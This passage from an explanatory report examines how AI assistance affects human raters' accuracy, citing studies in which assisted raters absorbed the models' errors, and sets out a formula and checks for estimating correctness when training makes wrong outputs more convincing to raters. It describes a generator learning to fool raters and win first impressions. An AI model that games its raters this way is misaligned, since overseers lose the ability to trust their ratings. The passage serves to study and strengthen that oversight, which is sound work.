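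The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, overall accuracy did not clearly improve, because they did significantly worse where the AI was wrong, though better where it was right.

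Combining the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence gave 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice. In a later round, more experienced raters reached 90.3% in the same setup without any help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Jain and colleagues collected about 15 evidence-assisted ratings per hour. At that rate, six ratings for each of the 280 uncertain sentences take about 114 hours.

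In a larger study, groups of human raters were less accurate than Claude Sonnet, with or without AI help, a drawback that matters more for a training loop. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer from three raters working without help was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. The groups' accuracy was 61.7% when raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, and 64.5% when Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

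These averages combine a fall in raters' accuracy on questions the models got wrong with a rise on questions the models got right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. The assisted raters shared more of the models' errors, so their ratings would be less useful for catching a critic with those same errors. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, and their assistants lacked search, which supplied the evidence in the Gemini study.

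Unaided human judgment is not always a better standard than a model's. To measure factual errors in GPT-5's answers, OpenAI used a language model with web access. People who assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the model had tended to catch more of the real errors than the people had.

### Ratings that can serve as a check

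Since training can change how easily an output fools people, developers need to test their raters in every round. They can include some outputs whose correctness they have established in another way, and record how many of the wrong ones the raters accept. The formula at the start of this section then gives an estimate of correctness:

c = (approval − f) / (a − f)

In that example, approval rose from 60% to 72.5% while correctness stayed at 50%. A developer who still assumed that raters accept 40% of wrong outputs would calculate that correctness had risen to 81%. Using the new acceptance rate of 65% gives the correct figure of 50%.

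This correction is imprecise when raters barely distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose raters now accept 80% of correct outputs and 65% of wrong ones, and the developer carefully checks 200 outputs from the new round, finding about 100 wrong. Those 100 give an estimate of f, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, with a standard error of about 5 points. Because the two acceptance rates are so close, that error becomes one of about 16 points in c, the share of outputs that are correct. The 200 checked outputs alone would give c with a standard error of 3.5 points. When wrong outputs are this convincing, the careful checks alone therefore give a better estimate than the correction, however many quick ratings the developer collects.

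A careful check has to use evidence from outside the output, such as the source text, a program's behaviour on difficult tests, or what happened after someone followed the advice. Raters can use search tools, but they should reach their own verdict before seeing one from the critic or a related model. The same raters should also judge outputs from successive rounds without knowing which round each came from.

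A poem or a conversation may have no correct answer to check against, in which case people's preferences are a large part of what matters. Developers can still ask some raters to judge the same outputs twice, first after a quick read and again after examining or using them. If the first ratings keep rising with each round of training but the second ratings do not, the generator is getting better at making a first impression.
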